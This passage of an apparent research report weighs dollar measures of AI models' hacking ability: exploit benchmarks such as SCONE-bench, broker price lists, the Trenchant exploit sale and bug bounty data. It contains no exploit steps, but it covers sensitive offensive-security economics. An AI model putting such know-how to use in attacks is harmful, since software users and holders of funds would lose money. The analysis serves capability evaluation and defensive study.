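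Both are good reasons not to invent a price, but they leave the most clearly offensive task out of the dollar total. Repairs account for about 88% of the dollars the eight agents earned on Detect and Patch, so a higher BountyBench total could mean that models had become better at fixing software without becoming more dangerous. Detect comes closest to measuring offence in dollars, because the agent must find a flaw and write a working exploit for it. But its dollar values are what projects paid to learn about the flaws, which may differ greatly from what an attacker could gain by using them.

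### Simulated theft from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain without a person approving each transaction. A flaw in one can let a thief withdraw other people's funds directly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues chose smart contracts for this reason, because to value a flaw in ordinary software they would have had to guess at the software's users, the consequences of an attack and the cost of repairs.

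SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains. For each one, the agent works on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. It has an hour to find the flaw and write an exploit, and it succeeds if it makes a net gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The researchers convert its gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

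Given eight attempts at each contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million. Many of the real thefts from these contracts happened before the models' training data ended, so Xiao and colleagues give separate results for contracts robbed after that. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts, for at most $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 was tested on only 20 of the 34 because it had the latest training data, and it exploited 13 of them for $3.7 million.

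The dollar score can distinguish between models that a pass rate would score equally. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also attacked other places with the same flaw.

### Contracts with no known flaw

Xiao and colleagues say the benchmark's revenue figures cannot be converted into profits, because every contract in it is known to be vulnerable. A real attacker would also pay to search contracts with no usable flaw. To include that cost, the team ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each, again in simulation, on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaw. Both agents found two new flaws, and their exploits took $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so its profit was $218.

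Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, gave newer models a similar test based on 541 real thefts, but told them the type of flaw and which function contained it. Across the 200 cases used for the exploit task, Codex with GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at an average cost of $2.39 per case. The returns on these tests are very different:

| Test | Agent | Reward | Running cost | Reward per dollar spent |
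|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, Detect | Codex CLI with o3 | $3,720 | $123 | about $30 |
| BountyBench, Patch | Codex CLI with o3 | $14,152 | $45 | about $316 |
| CyberChainBench, exploit task | Codex with GPT-5.5 | $57.4 million | $478 | about $120,000 |
| 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | GPT-5 | $3,694 | $3,476 | $1.06 |

The last row is the only one in which the agent had to search targets that might contain no flaws, and the agent barely broke even. The other rows leave out most of the cost of searching, because the researchers had already chosen targets with flaws worth money. The last row is therefore the best guide to what an attacker would have earned, though it comes from one search by a 2025 model and leaves out the cost of human labour.

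The return may well have improved since then. Most of the $3,476 went on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues expect that attackers could screen out many of these beforehand. They also found that the median number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations.

### Mythos Preview on twelve new thefts

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench. Anthropic's report that the model exploited every vulnerability tested refers to this version's 12 contracts, not the original 405. The thefts from these contracts all came to light after 1 January 2026, later than any compared model's training data. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

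This is strong evidence that the model could exploit flaws it had not read about, at least in small public programs that hold money. The published comparison covers only Anthropic's models, so it does not show how Mythos Preview compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic has since described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released.

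Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, so a stronger model could raise its score only by taking more money from them. The $35 million is also not comparable with earlier totals, because the contracts were different. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts in the first version, and Mythos Preview took more than nine times as much from 12, but some or all of that increase could come from the newer contracts holding more money.

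Cheng and colleagues compare Anthropic's models on the same 12 contracts. They report that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before. With so few contracts, a single high-value one can change this rate considerably. One of the 12 was exploited only by Mythos Preview, and another only by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

### A defender's dollar and a thief's dollar

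Defenders set the bounties in BountyBench, so if every project had paid twice as much, the agents' totals would have doubled even though the agents were no more capable. In SCONE-bench, a theft is limited by the money customers have put into the contract, which neither the thief nor the developer chooses. SCONE-bench's dollars are therefore closer to an amount of harm, since each one is money that somebody would have lost.

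However, they measure harm only where a flaw leads directly to money. Xiao and colleagues argue that attacks on smart contracts and on other software draw on similar skills, so their results give a lower bound on the economic impact of models' wider hacking ability. The skills probably overlap. But an attacker who breaks into an ordinary company still has to find something valuable and a way to profit from it, so the sum stolen from contracts can't be used as an estimate for other targets.

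OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a smart-contract test whose dollar figures come from what defenders pay to learn of flaws. Its 117 flaws come from 40 audits, most of them public competitions that reward outsiders for finding flaws. The Detect score counts both the share of known flaws an agent finds and the rewards attached to them. The exploit task runs on a clean local blockchain, sometimes with mock contracts, so it does not reproduce the sums at stake on the real one.

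The value of a repair also depends on how strictly the test checks it. The best agents solved 90% of BountyBench's Patch tasks. Huang and colleagues replayed past legitimate transactions to see whether a repaired contract still worked, and reported a best result of 23.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but its repair also left normal use intact in only 1.1%. The two tests cover different software and models, so the checks may explain only part of the gap. Even so, BountyBench's $14,000 for patches is probably more than the projects would have paid for the same work.

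### A few large sums decide the totals

BountyBench's largest award, $30,485, is more than three times what all eight agents earned on Detect combined. An agent that found only that flaw would have scored 2.5% but earned far more than any other agent. Two agents each solved exactly one Detect task. One earned $1,080, and the other earned $125 and made a profit of less than $10.

The imbalance is greater in smart contracts. In SCONE-bench's results on newer thefts, two contracts supplied 92% of the value. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million total from a single contract, and about $200,000 from its other 12 successes combined. In the thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, the median attacker made $49,000, but the average was $2.1 million because one attack accounted for $513 million.

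Such totals can rank models misleadingly. Huang and colleagues also score each exploit as a share of what the real thief took, capped at 100%, and average the shares so that every contract counts equally. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost level on this measure, at 43.7% and 43.3%, but GPT-5.5's dollar total was $57.4 million and GPT-5.4's was $25.3 million. GLM-5.1 scored only 24.9%, yet its total of $35 million was higher than GPT-5.4's.

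The amount of money lost in a hack is also a poor measure of its difficulty, so a tenfold rise in an agent's dollar score does not mean a tenfold rise in skill. For 48 of the contracts, Xiao and colleagues compared the money lost with several measures of code complexity and found almost no correlation. The loss depended mainly on how much money the contract held. Murray and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between payment and difficulty in BountyBench.

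Xiao and colleagues prefer the total anyway, because attackers care about how much they can steal, not how many flaws they find. This is reasonable for estimating possible losses, since a model that can empty one very rich contract is more dangerous than one that can empty twenty poor ones. But the estimate is very uncertain, because whether a model breaks into that one contract may be partly luck.

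### Memorised answers or a harder test

OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that sells smart-contract audits, objects that the models tested on EVMbench had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. It also examined part of the benchmark and judged that at least four flaws labelled as high severity could not be exploited. An agent that correctly ignored those flaws would lose marks.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 22 thefts that took place after all the models had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours per attempt, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The best agent in the same study scored 61.1% on EVMbench's own exploit tasks.

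Memorisation cannot be the whole reason for that fall. In SCONE-bench, Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were also newer than its training data, and it was older than most of the models Peng and colleagues used for exploits. The two tests gave agents very different amounts of help. SCONE-bench supplied the source code, the contract's balances, a tool for finding the best trades and a large starting balance, and allowed eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made their agents look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. They also ran their tests about a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so their result of zero is out of date as a limit on what models can do.

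Huang and colleagues found that scores for identifying flaws fell by 12 to 16 percentage points on attacks from 2025 onwards, while exploit scores fell by only 2 to 6. That would suggest memory helps more with recognising a flaw than with writing an exploit. However, they treat every attack since the start of 2025 as newer than the models' training data. OpenZeppelin dates the end of training data to May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, two of the models they tested. Some of these attacks may therefore have been in the training data, and the true effect of memory could be larger.

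BountyBench looks less exposed to this problem. Of the $9,700 earned on Detect, $7,920 was for flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Zhang and colleagues also searched the records for CVE numbers, which could indicate that a model had memorised a report. The agent gave the right number in 49 runs, but only three of those runs succeeded, and in all three the hint had included the number.

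### Money that a thief might not collect

SCONE-bench includes some of the practical difficulty of stealing. An agent must end with more of the blockchain's main currency than it started with, so it has to sell any other tokens it takes, and selling them can lower their price. But the agent starts with a million units of that currency. On Ethereum, that balance was worth billions of dollars at 2025 prices, and few attackers have that much. Real attackers can sometimes borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction, so the starting balance may be less of an advantage than it seems.

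The simulation also has no competing hackers, but in reality other hackers acted on both of the new flaws that Xiao and colleagues' agent found. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money at risk from the first, an anonymous hacker recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. Timing also affected the first flaw's value, which was about $2,500 when the agent found it but would have been nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract's token had more money behind it.

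The $550.1 million is also not an estimate of additional losses, because thieves had already robbed all 405 contracts, most of them before models could have done so. A model adds to losses only if it robs contracts that human thieves would have missed or takes more from each one. Only one of these tests, the search of 2,849 contracts, checked for such cases, and a human attacker also found one of the two flaws it uncovered within four days.

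## The Crowdfense price list and the Trenchant sale

The dollar totals in BountyBench and SCONE-bench do not include what governments and spyware companies pay for secret exploits they intend to use. Brokers advertise prices in the millions of dollars for the best of these exploits. A few court cases and leaks show what sellers received, and most of those payments were in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

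### What brokers advertise

Crowdfense is an exploit broker in the United Arab Emirates that sells to institutional customers. In 2024 it announced a budget of $30 million and payouts from $10,000 to $9 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The highest offer is for a full chain that reaches a phone by text message. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* gives a more detailed version of the list, as it stood in early April 2026. It includes these prices:

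| What the seller must deliver | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone zero-click full chain | $5–7 million |
| Chrome one-click full chain, mobile | $2–3 million |
| Chrome full chain, desktop | $1.5 million |
| Windows zero-click full chain | $1 million |
| Word or Excel RCE | $500,000 |
| Firefox full chain, desktop | $300,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet RCE | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear RCE | $50,000 |

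A zero-click exploit works without any action by the victim, while a one-click exploit needs the victim to do something, such as open a link. Cisco and Fortinet make firewalls and other network equipment for companies. The last row covers makers of home routers. Crowdfense considers only fully working exploits for unreported flaws, and it prices part of an exploit chain in proportion to the full chain.

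Zerodium was the first broker to publish a full price chart. On its last known list, it offered $2.5 million for an Android zero-click chain, $2 million for an iPhone one, $1 million for a zero-click Windows exploit and $500,000 for a Chrome chain. Crowdfense's iPhone offer is about three times as high as Zerodium's, but their Windows offers are the same. In 2019, Crowdfense offered at most $3 million for a phone chain. Advertised prices have risen a lot for phone exploits but not for Windows exploits. Better phone defences or growing demand for access to phones could explain the difference.

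The largest of these public offers came from Operation Zero, a broker launched in Russia in 2021. In September 2023 it advertised up to $20 million for full chains against iPhones or Android phones, citing high demand. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* describes this as a hundredfold increase from $200,000. A prosecutor later told a court that the announcement raised payouts to a range of $200,000 to $20 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). The prosecutor's version is more plausible, since a range could cover both single components and complete chains.

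At the time, Zerodium advertised a maximum of $2.5 million and Crowdfense a maximum of $3 million. Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, told TechCrunch that both were probably paying more and had not updated their price lists. He had an interest in making his own offer look less extraordinary, but Crowdfense tripled its public maximum the following year.

An advertisement also costs a broker almost nothing. The broker pays only if somebody delivers a working chain, and even then the two sides can still negotiate. A very high offer may be worth publishing just for the attention it attracts from researchers and the press.

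### Prizes at Pwn2Own

TrendAI runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. The initiative also holds the Pwn2Own contests, where researchers win money by breaking into fully patched products. In Toronto in 2023, the prize for a full chain on an iPhone or Google's Pixel phone was $250,000. In 2024, prizes ranged from $85,000 to $200,000 for browser chains in Vancouver and from $3,000 to $25,000 for home routers in Ireland.

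TrendAI calculates that Crowdfense would pay about 20–40 times as much as these prizes for a phone chain and about 2–5 times as much for a home router exploit. The router range is too narrow. Crowdfense's $50,000 router offer is twice the largest router prize but nearly 17 times the smallest, so TrendAI's own figures give a range of 2–17 times. The same method gives 20–47 times for phones. Comparing only the top prizes and offers gives 28 times for phones and twice for routers, so Crowdfense's premium for phones is still much larger.

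Much of that premium pays for secrecy. A flaw shown at Pwn2Own is reported to the maker, who fixes it, while a broker's customers can use an exploit for as long as nobody else notices the flaw. Contestants also get public credit, which they would not get from a secret sale.

But the contest's budget also limits its prizes. The whole Toronto event paid out about $1 million, while Crowdfense's price for a single iPhone chain is five to seven times that. The Zero Day Initiative's 2026 rules also restrict entry. Contestants must normally have already earned at least $15,000 from its bounty programme, and each may enter at most five exploits.

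### What the ranking may reflect

Difficulty probably explains much of the order of prices, because taking over a modern phone usually requires a whole chain of exploits. Crowdfense offers $5–7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, double the $2.5–3.5 million for a one-click chain through Apple's Safari browser. A zero-click chain is harder to build, but it is also more useful because the victim has no suspicious link to ignore or report. The price difference therefore does not separate difficulty from usefulness.

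The list is also too coarse to measure difficulty well. Crowdfense offers the same $100,000 for remote code execution on equipment from Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix, SonicWall, MikroTik, Huawei and Sophos. These products are unlikely to be equally hard to break into, so the broker has apparently put them all in one price band.

Exploits that are hard to make are usually scarce, but not always. If ten teams each spend a year building an iPhone exploit chain, a broker with nine in stock has little reason to pay full price for the tenth. No broker publishes its stock, so if AI models made exploits cheaper to produce, the prices brokers actually pay could fall for some time before any public price list changed.

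Demand differs between buyers and can reverse the order of their prices. Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* reports that in 2023 Operation Zero offered up to $200,000 for a Fortinet or SonicWall firewall exploit and up to $150,000 for a Microsoft Word exploit. Crowdfense offers five times as much for Word as for Fortinet. The technical work is much the same for any buyer, so at least one of these rankings must reflect something other than difficulty. Operation Zero's customers may have had more use for firewall exploits, or the broker may already have had enough Word exploits.

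Some buyers also value secrecy more than others do. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, contrasts the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the FBI. The NSA has intelligence targets that matter for many years, so it is careful not to use an exploit in ways that might expose it. The FBI usually needs evidence for one case and may have to defend its methods in court. An exploit likely to stay secret for five years could be very valuable to the NSA, while the FBI might be satisfied with one that works for a few months.

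### Cheap exploits and heavy use

Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, stand between an organisation's network and the internet. They are a good test of whether an exploit's price measures its danger. State-sponsored attackers exploit these devices heavily, yet for those with a published price, Crowdfense offers at most $100,000 per exploit, a fiftieth of its lowest offer for a zero-click iPhone chain.

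TrendAI's main example is Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway that lets employees reach their company's network from outside. It has about 33,000 installations worldwide, mostly in companies and governments. It connects directly to the directory of an organisation's user accounts, so an intruder who controls it is already deep inside the network. TrendAI counts four major campaigns against Ivanti's gateways within 18 months.

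In August 2025, the hacker magazine *Phrack* analysed files copied from an attacker's computer. *Phrack* attributed them to a North Korean group, but TrendAI thinks the attacker was more likely aligned with China. The files included tools for breaking into Ivanti devices, and the attacker had searched systematically for such devices in South Korea. TrendAI infers that the attacker had limited resources and treated exploits for edge devices as expendable. The browsing history also showed frequent use of AI services, especially to convert code between programming languages. This may have saved the attacker time, but it would not affect exploit prices.

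A cheap exploit can do more damage than an expensive one if the attacker uses it on more victims. TrendAI refers to campaigns in which one edge exploit worked against hundreds of organisations. If a buyer paid $100,000 for an exploit and broke into the networks of 200 organisations, it would cost $500 per victim. Another buyer might be just as satisfied to spend $5 million on an iPhone chain and use it on 20 people, at $250,000 per victim.

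TrendAI's price comparison gives only weak support for its conclusion that edge exploits are underpriced for the access they provide. The low premium over Pwn2Own prizes applies to home routers, because the contest did not include company firewalls from Cisco or Fortinet. Crowdfense lists Ivanti without a price, so TrendAI's main example has no price to compare. An exploit can also be cheap because many people know how to make one. TrendAI has a commercial reason to stress how attractive the devices are to attackers. The campaigns against these devices are better evidence of danger than the prices, and exploitation records are a more direct way to count them.

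In one of the Ivanti campaigns, an espionage group known as UNC5221 exploited a serious flaw that the company had patched in February 2025. The attacks began about a month after the patch, on gateways whose owners had not installed it. Brokers who want unreported flaws have no reason to pay for such an exploit. A model that turned patches into working exploits could make these attacks easier without producing anything on Crowdfense's list.

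Expensive exploits can also become more dangerous to ordinary people after they lose their market value. A flaw that a spy agency once used to watch a few people can later be used to attack anyone who has not updated their phone. Help Net Security's *Coruna* describes a kit of iPhone exploits that criminals used for financial crime. Some of the flaws it exploited had been zero-days in earlier attacks, and Apple had since fixed most or all of them. The kit could still attack phones running software from as late as December 2023.

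### Eight items from Trenchant

The most detailed recent record of what a broker paid comes from the theft of eight trade secrets from Trenchant. The company, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits and other hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing the secrets and selling them to a Russian broker. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the US Treasury has since identified the buyer as Operation Zero.

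The charging document, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), covers seven trade secrets stolen between April 2022 and June 2025 and an eighth sold that summer. It does not name the software they could be used to attack. Prosecutors elsewhere call them "cyber-exploit components", so some may have been single parts of an exploit chain.

Williams used the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each item. The court record includes the prices of three. He agreed to sell the first for about $240,000 in 2022, another for $2 million in December 2023, and the last for $500,000 in June 2025. The eight contracts together promised about $4 million, so the other five must have averaged roughly $250,000 each.

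He received much less, $1.3 million according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* notes that the court documents mention upfront payments of more than $1.3 million but give no total, so he may have received more. Prosecutors say he earned over $2.25 million from his job in the same period, which is more than he is known to have received for the eight secrets he sold.

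News reports often present a third figure, $35 million, as the company's loss. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that Williams admitted to causing a loss of that size. Williams himself first gave the estimate when FBI agents confronted him, and it covered at least two of the tools, not necessarily all eight. Prosecutors then asked the court to make him repay that amount.

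In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. This was on top of $1.3 million in restitution under his plea agreement. The companies had submitted evidence of their losses under seal, and the court cancelled the hearing where they were due to argue for a figure, so the basis for the $10 million is not public.

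| Value | Total | Average per item |
|---|---|---|
| Received by Williams | $1.3 million | $162,500 |
| Promised in the contracts | about $4 million | about $500,000 |
| Further restitution to the companies | $10 million | $1.25 million |
| Loss estimated by Williams | $35 million | $4.4 million over eight, or $17.5 million over two |

The averages hide large differences, since a single contract accounts for half of the money promised.

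### One set of goods, several values

The gap between $1.3 million and $4 million comes largely from the way exploit buyers pay. The full $4 million depended on the exploits continuing to work and on the seller remaining available to maintain them. An exploit can stop working whenever the software's maker issues an update, which a buyer cannot predict, so Operation Zero paid part of the price once it had confirmed that the code worked and promised the rest if the code kept working. For the $500,000 item, Williams was to receive $300,000 first and then two payments of $100,000. He received the first before FBI agents confronted him in August 2025, and the last was not due until September. One contract also included at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month.

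Williams was also in a weak position to bargain. He was selling under a false name and could hardly sue a buyer who refused to pay. Because he had stolen the tools, he could make money at almost any price, whereas Trenchant would have needed to cover its researchers' salaries and the cost of failed projects. The prices he accepted show what one buyer would pay an anonymous seller, and they may be far below what the tools cost to make.

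The much larger loss to Trenchant is plausible because the company could sell the same tool to several allied governments and charge each for support. The theft put all of that business at risk. A leaked exploit is more likely to reach someone who uses it carelessly, which could lead the software's maker to discover and fix the flaw. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. According to the Treasury, Operation Zero resold some of the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. A single payment to the thief does not reflect these resales or the original customers' losses.

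The $35 million estimate is uncertain. Williams gave it during a confession, without a published calculation, and his lawyer later complained that he had too little opportunity to challenge the company's evidence. The court's figure was $10 million, which is less than a third of that estimate but more than seven times what Williams is known to have received. An estimate of the harm based only on his earnings would therefore have been far too low.

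Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. The defence replied that Williams had picked the products he thought least likely to cause harm. Neither side has published a count of people or organisations attacked with the tools, so the case cannot show how a price of $162,500 relates to the damage done.

### How far below the offers were the payments?

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) divides Operation Zero's $20 million offer by the average of $162,500 and presents the result, a ratio of more than 120, as the most important figure in the market. The compilation is anonymous and credits AI research agents as its main contributors.

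Comparing the $20 million with the $1.3 million is misleading because the first was a maximum for a complete phone chain, while Williams sold eight unidentified components and the $1.3 million was only part of what his contracts promised. Crowdfense offers hundreds of thousands of dollars for an exploit that escapes the sandbox of Chrome or Safari. If Williams sold components of that kind, his contracts for $240,000 and $500,000 were close to ordinary advertised prices.

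According to the court record, the $2 million price of one contract, agreed in December 2023, was consistent with an offer the buyer had advertised that September. This suggests that Operation Zero's public prices were not entirely invented. But if the advertised range ran from $200,000 to $20 million, almost any large contract would have been consistent with it. The case does not establish a standard discount from advertised price to sale price.

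### Older documented sales

The compilation is more useful as an index, since it links each price to a court record, leak or news report, but its details need checking. For example, it dates Williams's sentence to October 2025, when he pleaded guilty, but the judge sentenced him in February 2026.

The security researcher Charlie Miller described one of the earliest documented exploit sales in his 2007 paper *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*. He offered a Linux kernel exploit to US government agencies. According to the compilation's entries for the paper, he declined one agency's offer of $10,000. Another offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and Miller eventually sold it for $50,000 without that condition. The eightfold difference between the lowest and highest prices came from the buyers and terms rather than the difficulty of writing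 the exploit.

A leak in 2015 exposed records from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used the company's emails to reconstruct what it paid for exploits. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists three exploits for Adobe's Flash software that Hacking Team bought from one Russian developer, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. The sales were non-exclusive, so the developer could sell the same exploits to other customers and might have earned much more from each than Hacking Team paid.

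For the third Flash exploit, the company paid 60% at first and 20% in each of the next two months. A decade later, Williams's $500,000 contract had the same 60/20/20 split. Both buyers seem to have worried that the exploit would stop working soon after they paid for it.

Hacking Team paid more for exclusive rights, but it also negotiated. It paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000, and $95,000 for a Windows exploit initially priced at $150,000, or about 80% and 63% of the asking prices. These discounts cannot be applied to Crowdfense's list, which gives a buyer's opening offers rather than sellers' asking prices. They do show that the first published or quoted price was negotiable.

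In 2016 the FBI paid far more, $900,000, for Azimuth Security to unlock an iPhone 5C that had belonged to an attacker in San Bernardino, California. The price comes from a 2021 *Washington Post* report, not a published contract. L3Harris bought Azimuth in 2018, and it became part of Trenchant.

The FBI paid $900,000 to get past the passcode on a phone it already had. Crowdfense's $5–7 million is for the harder task of taking over a phone remotely without its owner noticing. Because the products differ, the gap between the two prices doesn't show how much iPhone exploit prices have risen since 2016. The $900,000 also reflects the importance of a single terrorism investigation, and few police forces would pay that much to open an ordinary suspect's phone.

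### What prices could show about an AI model

Broker offers are suitable evidence of what a model would have to produce to interest the best-paid part of the market. If a model built a reliable zero-click chain for a current iPhone from unreported flaws, the list would show that buyers advertise millions of dollars for one, but not that the model had caused millions of dollars of harm or that a second chain would sell for the same amount.

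Existing benchmark results fall well short of what the brokers ask for. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code using 18 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. These results can't be valued by multiplying 18 by Crowdfense's $1.5 million price for a desktop Chrome chain, which would give $27 million. The flaws already had patches, the code was still inside the browser's sandbox, and a broker would not buy 18 chains at full price when a few would serve its customers.

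A fall in offers over time could support a claim that models had made exploits easier to produce, but the public lists are a poor way to detect such a fall. Crowdfense's main phone and browser offers were the same in April 2026 as in 2024, despite two years of rapid progress in AI. That might mean models had not yet affected supply, or only that nobody had revised the list. TrendAI consulted the list on 4 April, three days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that version can't reflect any reaction to the model.

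Pwn2Own prizes would be better evidence of skill. A winning entry has to work on a fully patched product in front of the organisers, which rules out copying an exploit for an old flaw. Winning prizes with little human help would be strong evidence that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in current software. The prize money would still be a poor estimate of what an attacker could gain, because the sponsor's budget limits it and it doesn't pay for secrecy.

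Actual sales can support a narrower claim about cost. Suppose a model could produce a component equivalent to one of those Williams sold. A buyer who would otherwise have paid $500,000 would save at most that amount minus the cost of running the model and testing the result. Operation Zero's customers might save more, since a broker normally charges more than it paid. This reasoning works only for attackers who can already buy exploits. A criminal group without access to brokers, or without enough money, would gain a capability it could not have bought, so the sale price would not limit the uplift.

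AI could also cause exploit sellers losses without attacking anybody. Trenchant's tools were valuable only while the flaws behind them remained secret and unpatched, so a model that independently found one of those flaws and reported it to the software's maker could destroy most of a tool's value. The $10 million and $35 million figures roughly indicate how much an exploit seller might lose this way, but they don't measure how many attacks the same model would make possible.

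## Google's paused open-source bounty and what bug bounties pay

Exploit brokers keep their sales secret, but software makers publish a good deal about the bug bounties they pay. They pay for tens of thousands of valid reports a year, so bounties look like a promising way to value the flaws an AI model can find. AI has also disrupted bounty programmes. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting one kind of report in its open-source programme because automated submissions, most of them invalid, had overwhelmed the people who check them.

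### Totals, averages and top awards

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations. HackerOne (2026) gives totals of $89.1 million in bounties and 92,194 valid reports for July 2025 to June 2026, or about $970 per report. The average for paid reports is probably higher, because some organisations accept reports without paying for them. For the previous year, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* gives an average bounty of $1,090, but its totals of $81 million and 84,900 valid reports work out to $954 per report.

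The figures for Google and Apple give larger averages, but these are per person. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports record payments for 2025, and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the total at $17.1 million for 747 researchers, or about $22,900 each. Apple said in October 2025 that it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Apple doubles security bounty to $2 million* divides the two figures and calls the result, $43,750, the average award. But one researcher can earn several awards. If each had earned four, the average award would be about $11,000.

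Apple's top award is $2 million, for a zero-click chain that could do what the most sophisticated commercial spyware does. Bonuses can raise it above $5 million, close to the $5–7 million that Crowdfense offers for an iPhone chain. Apple also pays $1,000 for reports of low-impact problems outside its reward categories. If a programme paid $2 million for one report and $1,000 each for 99 others, the average payment would be $20,990. The median would be $1,000, even if the top award were $5 million.

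A maximum award may also be one that nobody has ever earned. Apple offers $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which checks the software people install on a Mac, and $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts. Nobody had demonstrated either attack when Apple announced these awards. The largest payments Apple mentioned were $500,000 each, a quarter of its new top award of $2 million, and it had made several of them.

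Google's largest Chrome bounties are many times its average payment. In 2024, Google received 337 valid reports about the browser and paid $3.4 million, about $10,000 per report, with a largest award of $100,115 (Google, 2025). In 2025 it paid $250,000, about 25 times the 2024 average, for full-chain attacks that escaped Chrome's sandbox, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

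The averages also depend on which products researchers look at. At an invitation-only hacking event for its cloud services in June 2025, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. At another such event in Las Vegas that August, it paid $380,000 for 77 reports, or about $4,900 each.

A few programmes pay much of the bounty money on HackerOne too. According to Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million! HackerOne* (2025), the average active programme paid about $42,000 in the year to June 2025. The ten largest paid $21.6 million between them, and the 100 largest paid $51 million. The platform had just over 1,950 programmes, so the other 1,850 or so paid an average of about $16,000 each that year.

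Google's and Apple's announcements give totals and top awards but no medians, which would give a better idea of an ordinary payment. HackerOne publishes the median, average and 95th-percentile bounty for each industry and severity level, so that customers can compare their rewards with those of similar organisations. The upper end varies widely by industry. In 2024, HackerOne reported that the 95th-percentile bounty reached $1 million among cryptocurrency and blockchain organisations, where a flaw can lead directly to stolen money.

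### What higher rewards bought Google

In July 2024 Google sharply raised the rewards in its main bounty programme. The maximum for running code on its servers through its most important applications rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Google had not substantially changed these rewards since 2013, so the increase made a useful natural experiment. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, analysed the increase using 957 confirmed flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The study excluded later reports because in 2025 AI tools became popular with bug hunters and other companies raised their rewards.

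Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in flaws reported per month divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the payment doubled the number reported.

| Flaws reported | Per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, then 48.3 | $1,507, then $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
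| High or critical severity | 9.9, then 15.3 | $2,292, then $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5, then 4.7 | $5,064, then $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |

After Google raised its bounties, it paid almost three times as much per flaw and received about 37% more flaws. The response was much stronger for Tier 0, the products where an attack would have global impact. The estimated elasticity for Tier 0 is 7.24, but the interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44 because there were few cases. The published proportions imply about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it.

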